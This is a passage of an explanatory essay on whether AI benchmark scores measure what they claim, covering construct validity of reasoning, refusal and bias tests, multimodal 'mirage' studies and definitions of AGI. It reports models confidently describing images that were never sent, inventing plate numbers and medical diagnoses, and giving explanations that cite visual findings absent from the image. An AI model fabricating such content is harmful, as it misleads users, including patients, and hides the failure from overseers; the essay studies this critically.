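Rankings throw away a lot of information, so Desai and colleagues also looked at answers to individual items on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer simply right or wrong. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is:

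P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is 50% when the two are equal and about 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty.

The team took two benchmarks at a time and fitted this equation twice, once giving each model a single ability for both benchmarks and once giving it a separate ability for each. The team hid 20% of the answers during fitting and checked how well each version predicted them. It scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the equation gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, a second ability should hardly improve the predictions.

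| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Pairing a knowledge benchmark with a reasoning benchmark produces a gain between those from pairing two knowledge benchmarks and pairing two reasoning benchmarks. Treating knowledge and reasoning as separate abilities therefore adds almost nothing to the predictions, which supports the result from the rankings.

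The results for refusal and over-refusal are weaker evidence of discriminant validity than they appear. Over-refusal tests use harmless questions that sound dangerous to catch models that are too cautious. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on these tests, with an average correlation of −0.42. A single tendency to refuse would raise one score and lower the other. The equation with one shared ability can't represent a trait that works in opposite directions, so the gain of 0.062 could arise even if refusal and over-refusal were not two separate traits.

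### The effect of the answer format

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, the psychologists who set out the convergent and discriminant checks in 1959, also asked whether tests agree merely because they use the same method. Two multiple-choice exams in different subjects may both favor students who are good at eliminating options. Similarly, language models' scores can depend on how well they follow instructions about the form of the answer and, for longer replies, on how a second model grades them.

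Desai and colleagues examined whether their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks measure the abilities they name. They sorted the benchmarks by format into multiple choice, short answers that must match a key, and free replies that a language model judges. They then used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a label and whether it shared a format. Both helped predict the correlation, but the coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared label. When the team reduced format to whether or not a language model judged the replies, the coefficient for format was 0.526 and the label no longer helped predict the correlation.

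This result is less damning than it sounds, because the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of using a judge from the effect of testing refusal. Only the refusal tests in this comparison used a language model as judge, and all but one of them did, so the pairs of tests that both use a judge are almost the same as the pairs that both test refusal. The exception is a multiple-choice refusal test, and its rankings resemble those of other multiple-choice tests more than those of the other refusal tests. That favors the format explanation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from one benchmark.

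The bias benchmarks provide better evidence because several of them score gender and race separately. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, gender scores should agree across benchmarks. Instead, a benchmark's gender score agreed far more closely with its own race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores, by 0.72 on average. A model's rank depended mostly on the benchmark and very little on which group the questions were about.

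### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

Of those benchmarks, BBQ matters most because companies use it in model launches. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only measure of bias that OpenAI reported when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the only one Anthropic reported when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable". The last is correct, because the text contains no information about how strong either of them is. A model that associates men with greater strength will answer John, but so might a model without this bias that fails to detect that the information is missing.

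BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. The team compared the average strength of the correlations, ignoring their direction, and found a difference of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ accuracy by improving its reasoning, without making the model any less prejudiced.

Another bias test seems to depend on knowledge. The model reads facts about a person, including race and gender, and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. The score depends on how much the model's answers differ between groups. A model that knows more about real differences in income may produce larger gaps and so look more biased. The score can't show whether using that knowledge counts as bias, because that depends on how bias is defined.

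The method can also support a benchmark's existing label. The team found that OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, fitted that label much better than it fitted reasoning, knowledge or comprehension.

### How far these results go

Desai and colleagues list several limits in their work. Benchmark authors often describe their constructs so vaguely that weak agreement could mean either a bad measurement or a different idea of the construct. The labels are broad for the same reason. The item response analysis assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, which is probably false for some of them. The team also did not account for a general ability that may raise scores on every kind of test.

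The results don't seem to depend on old models. The team split its models into those released before October 2024 and those released later, and eight of the nine main findings held in both groups. The ninth pointed the same way but was less certain with fewer models. On the four benchmarks where the team could replace the default judge with another language model, doing so changed little. But the sample doesn't include the leading models of late 2026. It also covers only single exchanges, so the findings may not apply to benchmarks for agents.

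The failure to account for general ability is the most serious of these limits. Suppose mathematical skill and geographical knowledge are entirely separate, but developers who build a bigger model usually improve both. Across a mixed group of small and large models, the two sets of scores will rise together, and the tests will seem to measure the same thing. The correlation would reflect how companies build models and would be weak evidence about whether the abilities are distinct.

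### Separating size from ability

Kearns tries to separate how a model's size, its abilities and error specific to the test each affect its score. The data are the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks ranging from counting objects to detecting sarcasm.

Psychologists usually analyze scores like these with a factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a test-taker's scores, f is a shorter list of underlying abilities, and L holds the weights for how much each test depends on each ability. The error term, e, is whatever affects only one test, such as a confusing instruction. Kearns objects that this equation leaves out the size of an AI model, which has no equivalent in people but strongly affects what the model can do. Computer scientists do use size to predict scores, but one of their main methods for extracting abilities has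 no error term, so its estimates of ability include the quirks of each test.

Kearns's model keeps the error term and lets each ability depend on the logarithm of the AI system's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The curve flattens out at both ends, whereas a straight line would let scores fall below the level of guessing or rise above 100%.

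The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 once Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could predict. Model size therefore explains some of the agreement between tests, but much of that agreement remains without it.

In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks shared. Kearns regards it as mostly a stand-in for size. In the new model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first is strongest on counting and simple parsing, the second on sarcasm and commonsense judgments about causes, and the third on keeping track of things over many steps. If Kearns is right, it is at least a bad idea to name a dominant factor before checking for size, whether or not such a factor would be evidence of general intelligence.

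Kearns's own results only partly support the explanation, however. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced nearly the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference. The three new factors are also still related to size.

The evidence that the new model works better is also mixed. Adding parameter count improved two standard measures that reward a model for explaining the data simply, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. Kearns then hid one subtask at a time and tried to predict the best models' scores on it from their other scores. The new model had a lower error than the computer scientists' method on 12 of the 19 subtasks and a lower average error (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). Both did much better than parameter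 count alone, which had an average error of 3.561, so the other scores contain information about ability that parameter count lacks.

Kearns and Freiesleben also disagree about where the constructs should come from. Freiesleben would start with a theory of human abilities, so that "reasoning" keeps the meaning people expect. Kearns thinks imposing such a theory on language models distorts the results, and would derive the constructs from the scores. Earlier evidence favors Kearns, since Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to sort leaderboard tests into the abilities of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and couldn't get an acceptable fit. But Kearns could interpret the three factors only after seeing which subtasks they went with, and nothing guarantees that they match any ability a buyer cares about. As a next step, Kearns suggests specifying the abilities in advance and testing whether the data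 fit them.

### When a construct has many sides

All these methods treat disagreement between tests of the same construct as a warning sign, but some good measures have parts that needn't agree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and color. A baby can do well on one and badly on another, and the score is still a good measure because each part matters for its own sake.

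AI safety may consist of several separate traits. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still leak private information, and there is no obvious reason why a test of one should predict the other. Even a narrower label such as gender bias could cover separate traits. A model might have few prejudices about women's jobs and many about their morals, so two sound tests of gender bias could rank it differently. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of benchmarks have a construct defined as a composite of several parts, so the objection that sound tests can disagree could apply to most of the field. Desai and colleagues accept this objection and say explicitly that low agreement among safety tests doesn't show that anyone built them badly.

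The objection is a good one, but it doesn't justify the label. The Apgar score works because doctors know which five things go into it and how many points each is worth. If "bias" is a composite, benchmark developers need to say which parts their test covers, and preferably report a score for each, as Bean and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a buyer who reads that a model did well on a bias test can't tell which kind of bias was tested. Two tests of the same part should also agree. If developers respond to every disagreement by dividing the construct again, no result could count against a benchmark.

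Bias has many sides, which may explain why bias tests disagree with one another, but that doesn't explain why BBQ accuracy follows reasoning scores more closely than it follows other measures of bias. It also doesn't help defend the capability benchmarks, whose results agree too closely with one another. Someone defending those benchmarks' labels would need to find models that reason well but know little, or the reverse, and show that the tests distinguish between them.

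## Whether tests with images measure seeing

Companies also publish scores on multimodal tests, whose items combine text with images, video or sound. A good score on questions about X-rays is supposed to show that a model can read X-rays. A simple way to check this is to remove the X-rays and see how far the score falls.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tried an extreme version of this on ReXVQA, a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public practice questions with the X-rays removed, and tested it on held-out questions, also without X-rays. The model scored higher than all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

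The small model probably hadn't memorized the answers, because it never trained on the test questions and its developer had released the underlying model about nine months before the benchmark appeared. It must have learned to use the wording of the questions and options to pick answers that tend to be right. This is called shortcut learning, in which a model learns a rule that works on the test items instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. Nguyen's classifier also uses a shortcut when it recognizes cows by the grass around them, though it finds that shortcut in the picture rather than the text.

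The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, says of this result that "you know something is deeply wrong". ReXVQA is certainly flawed as a test of reading X-rays. But the top-scoring model was text-only and had been trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind, so its score is little evidence of what multimodal models do with the images they receive.

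### Describing pictures that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues also tested commercial models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories including brain scans, birds and floor plans, and sent them with no image attached. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. On average, more than 60% of a model's replies did neither. Gemini 3 Pro gave a license plate number as BYR 3342, from Texas, and the size of a crowd as exactly 98 people. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

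The team calls this the mirage effect. How often it happens depends a lot on the set-up. A routine instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models, while the same companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on a mix of related, unrelated and blank images. In a student's medical study described in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time.

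A model that invents a missing image is dangerous if an upload fails. The Stanford team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It named diseases far more often than it reported a normal result, and melanoma and heart attacks were among the common diagnoses. But inventing an image raises a benchmark score only if the model also gives the right answer.

### How much of the score is left

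To measure this, Asadi and colleagues use a "mirage score", which is a model's accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. They calculated it for four models on six popular benchmarks, three of them medical, using the same prompts with and without images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones toward the top.

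These ratios include lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test with the images and 60% without them. The ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. But a model that picked options at random would score 25%, and nobody would say it had kept any ability. Chance correction subtracts this from both figures:

corrected ratio = (accuracy without images − chance)/(accuracy with images − chance)

This gives (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 0.64. The correction matters most when there are few answer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% on such a test with the images would have an uncorrected ratio of 0.71 even if it guessed at random without them.

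Asadi and colleagues also published how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks, which is enough to apply the correction. Random guessing scores 20% on average on MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medicine), and 25% on the version of MMMU-Pro (college subjects) that they used.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Ratio | Corrected ratio |
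|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
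| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

The average ratio here is 0.63, and it falls to 0.47 after the correction. Two rows also contradict the paper's claim that the models' accuracy without images was always greater than the amount the images added. Gemini 3 Pro got 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

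The correction assumes that a model always picks an option, but a model may decline to answer without the image. It then gets no points, not even those it would have got by guessing. Gemini 3 Pro's low ratios could therefore mean that it relies less on the text or that it declines more often.

Even so, keeping about half of the above-chance score without images is a lot for tests of visual understanding. This is a particular problem for MMMU-Pro, whose creators had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

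### Telling the model to guess

Such filters may miss questions partly because of how people apply them. A common method is to tell a model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with simply leaving the image out. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three benchmarks in the table when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

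They suggest that a model told to guess uses only the obvious clues, whereas a model that assumes there is an image also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. In support of this, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on two medical benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. But the instruction to guess also asked the model to write out its reason, so the two prompts differed in more than one way, and they acknowledge that their explanation is an inference. Whatever the mechanism, benchmark designers can't assume that a question requires the image just because a model failed it when told to guess.

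### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for repairing existing benchmarks:

1. Give every model in the comparison the whole benchmark without images.
2. Remove each question that at least one of them got right.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the practice questions and the removed ones, and remove whatever it gets right too.
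4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, this time with images.

They applied this procedure to the same three models and benchmarks, without the optional step. It left 240 of MicroVQA's 1,042 questions, 514 of MedXpertQA-MM's 2,000 and 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730, about a quarter of each.

These removals don't by themselves show that the benchmarks are flawed, because B-Clean would also remove much of a flawless one. On a five-option test whose text contains no clues, each model guesses wrong 80% of the time, so three models guessing independently all get a question wrong only 51% of the time (0.8³ is 0.512). B-Clean would remove the other 49% of questions. On a four-option test it would remove 58%, and with ten models in the comparison it would remove nearly everything.

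*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a screen for legal multiple-choice questions that is much less sensitive to luck. A model attempts each question blind eight times, with the options in a random order each time, and the question is removed only if at least five attempts are correct. With four options, a model guessing at random would reach five correct answers about 2.7% of the time. The researchers also screen the questions with one model and report results for others. But the screen keeps many questions that contain useful clues. If the screening model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly blind on each attempt, the screen would keep 64% of such questions.

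The scores after cleaning are more informative than the number of questions removed. All three models had answered every remaining question wrong without the image, so a model that ignored the images would score zero if it repeated its earlier answers and about 20% or 25% if it guessed afresh. The three models scored between 67.1% and 72.8% on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, which is strong evidence that they were using the images. On the cleaned MedXpertQA-MM, they scored between 39.1% and 52.3%, also well above chance.

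On the MicroVQA questions that B-Clean kept, the three models scored 15.4% to 23.2%, which is about what guessing would give. Their scores on the full MicroVQA, all above 60%, are therefore poor evidence that they can read microscope images. The low scores are not proof that the models can't read the images at all, because B-Clean tends to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer. A model that sensibly combines text with the image will do worse on those questions than on ordinary ones.

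Asadi and colleagues also report that the models' order changed on two of the three benchmarks, which they take as a sign that text clues had inflated the old rankings. In both cases, only the second and third models swapped places. The gaps between them after cleaning were 1.1 and 2 points, and each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all three benchmarks before and after cleaning. The team warns that B-Clean scores are only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

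### Changing the questions

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, tested six models in more ways. Most of the questions come from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA, and pair a short case description with one or more images.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. This gap is at least partly due to the benchmarks themselves, since clinicians who rated them for the study judged that JAMA's questions were mostly solvable from the text and that NEJM's were visually demanding.

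The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. The text of a typical question is only "What is the diagnosis?" and five options. Without the image, GPT-5 got 37.7% right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did about as well. Random guessing would get 20%, and the margin of error is about 7 points, so guessing doesn't explain these scores. GPT-4o got 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

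Gu and colleagues suggest that the models scored the extra points because they had seen some of these questions online, or had learned which diagnoses are common and which tend to appear together. They tested this by changing the answer options. The table gives GPT-5's accuracy on the 175 questions. A distractor is a wrong option, and the irrelevant replacements came from other questions.

| Change to the options | Without image | With image |
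|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| New order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One distractor replaced with "Unknown" | 42.9% | 71.7% |
| One irrelevant distractor | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two irrelevant distractors | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three irrelevant distractors | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| Four irrelevant distractors | 20.0% | 90.9% |

The effect of reordering the options is weak evidence that models rely on their position. Gu and colleagues treat GPT-5's 5.7-point drop without the image as a sign that it relied on position, but they attribute the 4.6-point rise with the image partly to chance. The two changes are nearly the same size, since the drop amounts to ten questions and the rise to eight. Without images, o4-mini's score didn't change.

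Random guessing could also explain the "Unknown" result. Removing one of five plausible options raises a random guesser's score from 20% to 25%, and GPT-5's gain was about that size. The prompt had also told the models to reply only with an option. The team had expected a model without the image to choose "Unknown", and took the higher score as a sign that it was working by elimination.

Replacing the distractors is much more revealing. As more of them were replaced, GPT-5's score without the image fell steadily to exactly chance. Its earlier points above chance must have come from the particular set of options, either because it remembered the question or because it had learned how question writers choose distractors to go with a right answer. Neither would help a doctor, who has to diagnose patients without a list of five options.

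With the image, however, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy to 90.9%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that apparent competence may come from "shallow elimination heuristics". But GPT-5 scored 20% on the same questions without the image, so it must have used the image to eliminate the irrelevant options. The other models scored 68 to 82 points higher with the image than without it. Telling a skin rash from a broken bone takes less skill than telling two rashes apart, so the task is easier than the original, but it still requires looking at the picture.

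### Swapping the images

Another test changed the image but kept the question and options the same. For 40 NEJM questions, the team replaced the image with one showing a condition named in a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models in this test, rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers and fail to revise their answers when the image changes.

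GPT-5 would have scored far below 51.7% if it had ignored the new image and kept its old answer, because the old answer was now wrong. It seems to have followed the new image about half the time. Unclear pictures may have caused some of the remaining errors. The team found the new pictures through Google Image Search and checked them by hand, but acknowledges that they may be less clear than the originals. In one published example, the new picture is meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered Paget disease. This was not the old answer either, so the models had not failed to revise. It is reasonable to suspect the picture when five models make the same unusual mistake.

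A better version of this test would have doctors answer the swapped questions too. If their accuracy also fell by 30 points, the drop would not be evidence of a flaw in the models.

Gu and colleagues combine their results into a single robustness score, which is hard to interpret and much less useful than the separate results. One part of the score penalizes a model for losing accuracy when the image is removed, while another penalizes it for staying accurate without the image on questions that need one. A third part penalizes a model for doing better with the image when the distractors are easier, although anyone who can see would also do better.

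### The explanations and the reports

In the sixth test, the team asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD. Accuracy fell for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers then read the explanations and describe three kinds of fault. Some explanations supported a right answer with features that weren't in the image. In others, the model misread the image at the start and its later reasoning reinforced the mistake. Others described parts of the image in a neat order without getting closer to the answer.

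Gu and colleagues' audit was qualitative and gives examples of each fault but no rates. It shows that a right answer can come with an invented visual finding, which bears on the faithfulness of explanations in general, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Asadi and colleagues found the same problem when models had no image at all. The models' descriptions of missing images looked just like their descriptions of real ones, so a reader couldn't tell from the explanation whether the model had seen anything.

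The Microsoft team also had the models write reports on chest X-rays and compared them with radiologists' reports. GPT-5 had beaten GPT-4o by 14 points on the NEJM questions, but GPT-4o's reports scored better on all five measures. A report requires many specific findings, with no options to choose from. The two tasks rank the models differently at reading medical images, which is a sign of poor convergent validity. But this is only one pair of models, and automatic measures of report quality are imperfect.

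### Do models use the images they get?

Critics of these studies can fairly reply that text is legitimate evidence. A radiologist normally knows why a patient came in, and a patient with a fever and a productive cough may well have pneumonia. A model that ignored this information would be worse at diagnosis. So JAMA's questions may be a decent test of diagnosing from case descriptions, but it is a mistake to use them as a test of reading images. This argument doesn't apply to clues that exist only in the benchmark, such as which wrong answers are offered.

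Asadi and colleagues say a model should ask for a missing image instead of answering. That standard is right for a medical product but harsh for a benchmark run in which most prompts required the model to select exactly one answer.

A more important reply is that success without an image doesn't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. Asked the color of a banana in a photograph, most people could say yellow without looking, but they would probably look anyway. Asadi and colleagues accept this. They argue that the usual scores don't show whether a model used the image, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming models never do.

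In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish answers that depend on the image from those that don't, using two openly available models. They labeled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if its response without the image objected that the image was missing. They then trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity while it had the image. The classifiers did better than chance, so the model's internal activity differs between the two kinds of answer. But the team acknowledges that the label is only a stand-in for whether the model used the image. If a model used a picture of a banana to answer "yellow", that answer would still count as mirage-like if the model also answered "yellow" without the picture.

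Based on their results, they suggest that the model sometimes answers from clues in the text and sometimes forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, cleaning up the wording of questions would help only with the first problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trains models to refuse when the image doesn't support the question. The remaining errors are mostly in cases where valid and wrong images are hard to tell apart.

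Direct evidence that models use images comes from benchmarks that try to exclude text clues from the start. In *Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from radiology teaching cases with several images each. They dropped cases whose history gave away the diagnosis and questions that text-only models could solve. Accuracy rose steadily as models received more of a case's images, which wouldn't happen if their answers didn't depend on the images. The best model still reached only 57.2% on five-option questions. The team checked 202 reasoning steps and found errors in 44, about three quarters of which involved misreading an image.

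### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those tested in both main studies. Gu and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the newest models in Asadi and colleagues' study date from the end of 2025. The studies' percentages shouldn't be quoted as facts about the systems on sale in late 2026. Their criticisms of the benchmarks still apply, because the clues are still in the questions and newer models may be better at finding them.

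*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent check on a different benchmark. Its 522 tasks ask about things that a picture or video implies but doesn't show, such as why someone stopped running after a bus. Models write their own answers, with no options to eliminate, and a second model checks each answer against a list of required points. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6% right, compared with 93.1% for people. Without the pictures and videos, it got 6.6%.

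That is a ratio of 0.12, far below any in Asadi and colleagues' study. GPT-6 Astra solved only four tasks on all three blind attempts, and its successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers. The difference probably has more to do with the test than with the model, because free answers are much harder to guess and reviewers had rejected about 85% of the tasks originally written. The team ran no other model blind, so the result doesn't show whether other current models depend on the images as much.

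A low blind score also can't rule out shortcuts in the picture itself, like the grass around the cows, or show what the test measures. Guo and colleagues describe their benchmark as a test of intuitive reasoning, and they discarded tasks that depended purely on perception. But when they sorted 8,573 failed answers by cause, 53% were errors of perception, such as misjudging size or direction, and only 5% were errors of logic.

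## Whether high scores show general intelligence

Reading X-rays is a narrow ability, but when a model leads on many tests at once, people often conclude that it has general intelligence, or is close to artificial general intelligence (AGI). This is the most ambitious form of claim 2, and it is hard to assess because people mean quite different things by "general".

### What "general" can mean

The simplest meaning of general intelligence is a high average over many different tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", in which Bubeck and colleagues based their case on GPT-4's ability to solve new tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. An average is easy to calculate, but it depends on which tests are included and can hide a complete failure on one of them.

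Psychologists usually use "general intelligence" to mean g, a common factor that they extract from test scores by factor analysis. It summarizes the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. The scores of AI models also rise and fall together, so researchers can extract a common factor from them. But a common factor describes how the members of a group differ and doesn't measure how good any of them is. Suppose ten pocket calculators differ only in how run-down their batteries are. Their scores on addition, division and square roots will rise and fall together, and factor analysis will produce a strong common factor, which is battery charge. For AI models, Kearns thinks the common factor is mostly a proxy for model size.

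The AI researcher François Chollet proposed a third meaning in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", which defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Two people might become equally good at a card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. If neither had a head start from similar games, the faster learner is more intelligent by this measure, but both would score the same on a test of how well they now play.

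A system can be general in one of these senses and not the others. A model that has practiced every existing exam may have a high average score yet fail to learn anything new, while a bright six-year-old would have a low average on university exams but can learn a new game in minutes.

### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to make AGI measurable in *A Definition of AGI*. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also recommends, to identify ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. To measure these, they adapt tests that psychologists give to people.

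| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something and retain it, such as the plot of a story or a user's standing preferences. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, although it got full marks for mathematics.

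A system's scores on individual abilities are much more useful than its total. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but a system could still score 90 and be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix this with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so one very low score greatly lowers the result. GPT-4 scored 100% on four parts of general knowledge and zero on the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average is 80, and the paper gives its geometric mean as 6.3.

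This overcorrects. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, and the figure of 6.3 comes from replacing the zero with 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would give about 40. A strict geometric mean over the ten abilities in the table would be zero for both models, hiding the large improvement between them.

The definition can be applied to these models without a formula. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that parity with an educated adult requires the full profile, so the systems tested in 2025 don't qualify. The paper also finds that the definition leaves unclear whether a system only needs to perform when prompted or must also act on its own initiative.

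A theory of human abilities may not apply to AI at all. Ilić and Gignac couldn't get language models' scores to fit these abilities, so ten points for "on-the-spot reasoning" may not represent the same thing in a model as in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave physical skills out of their score, and they say it doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate.

### The argument from scores to general intelligence

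The argument that high scores show general intelligence has roughly these steps:

1. The system scores highly on a wide range of tests.
2. The scores reflect the abilities that the tests name.
3. The tests are a fair sample of what a generally intelligent system can do.
4. The system would do about as well on new tasks that nobody had prepared it for.
5. A system like that is generally intelligent.

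Premise 1 is true of the leading models. Premise 2 is doubtful for many of the tests people cite, because Desai and colleagues found that scores on reasoning tests agree no more closely with each other than with scores on knowledge tests.

The narrowness of test formats is a problem for premise 3. Most tests set a self-contained problem with an answer that a program or a judge can check. Much of what people use their intelligence for doesn't fit this format, such as deciding which problem is worth working on or noticing that an instruction was a mistake. School exams are narrow as well, but employers learn something from them because people who pass exams have been observed in jobs for a very long time. No comparable record connects language models' test scores to their performance on everything else, and the available evidence suggests that their abilities are correlated differently from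 ours.

Premise 4 fails if developers train towards the test. Chollet designed his first benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to prevent this. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help. Even so, the winners of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private tasks with a program that blindly tried combinations of hand-written operations.

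*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the series, describes a subtler way that developers could later get around the design. A developer can have a model generate new tasks in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these tasks, an unseen one is unlikely to be very new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used ARC's code for colors, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This shows that the model had trained on ARC material, as one would expect with a famous public benchmark, but it doesn't show how many points the training added.

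The third common objection is that models fail at easy things while succeeding at expert ones. A person who can prove theorems can normally also count coffee mugs, so a model that proves theorems but can't count mugs suggests that it proves them by some less general means. The foundation explains that a reasoning model does well wherever it has enough knowledge of the field and its training included exact feedback on which answers were right. It says human reasoning isn't bound by knowledge of a field, which seems overstated, since people also reason much better about familiar subjects. The objection doesn't depend on this difference, because a model that fails at something almost anyone can learn in five minutes is not yet generally intelligent in Chollet's sense.

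It does depend on the failure being real.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

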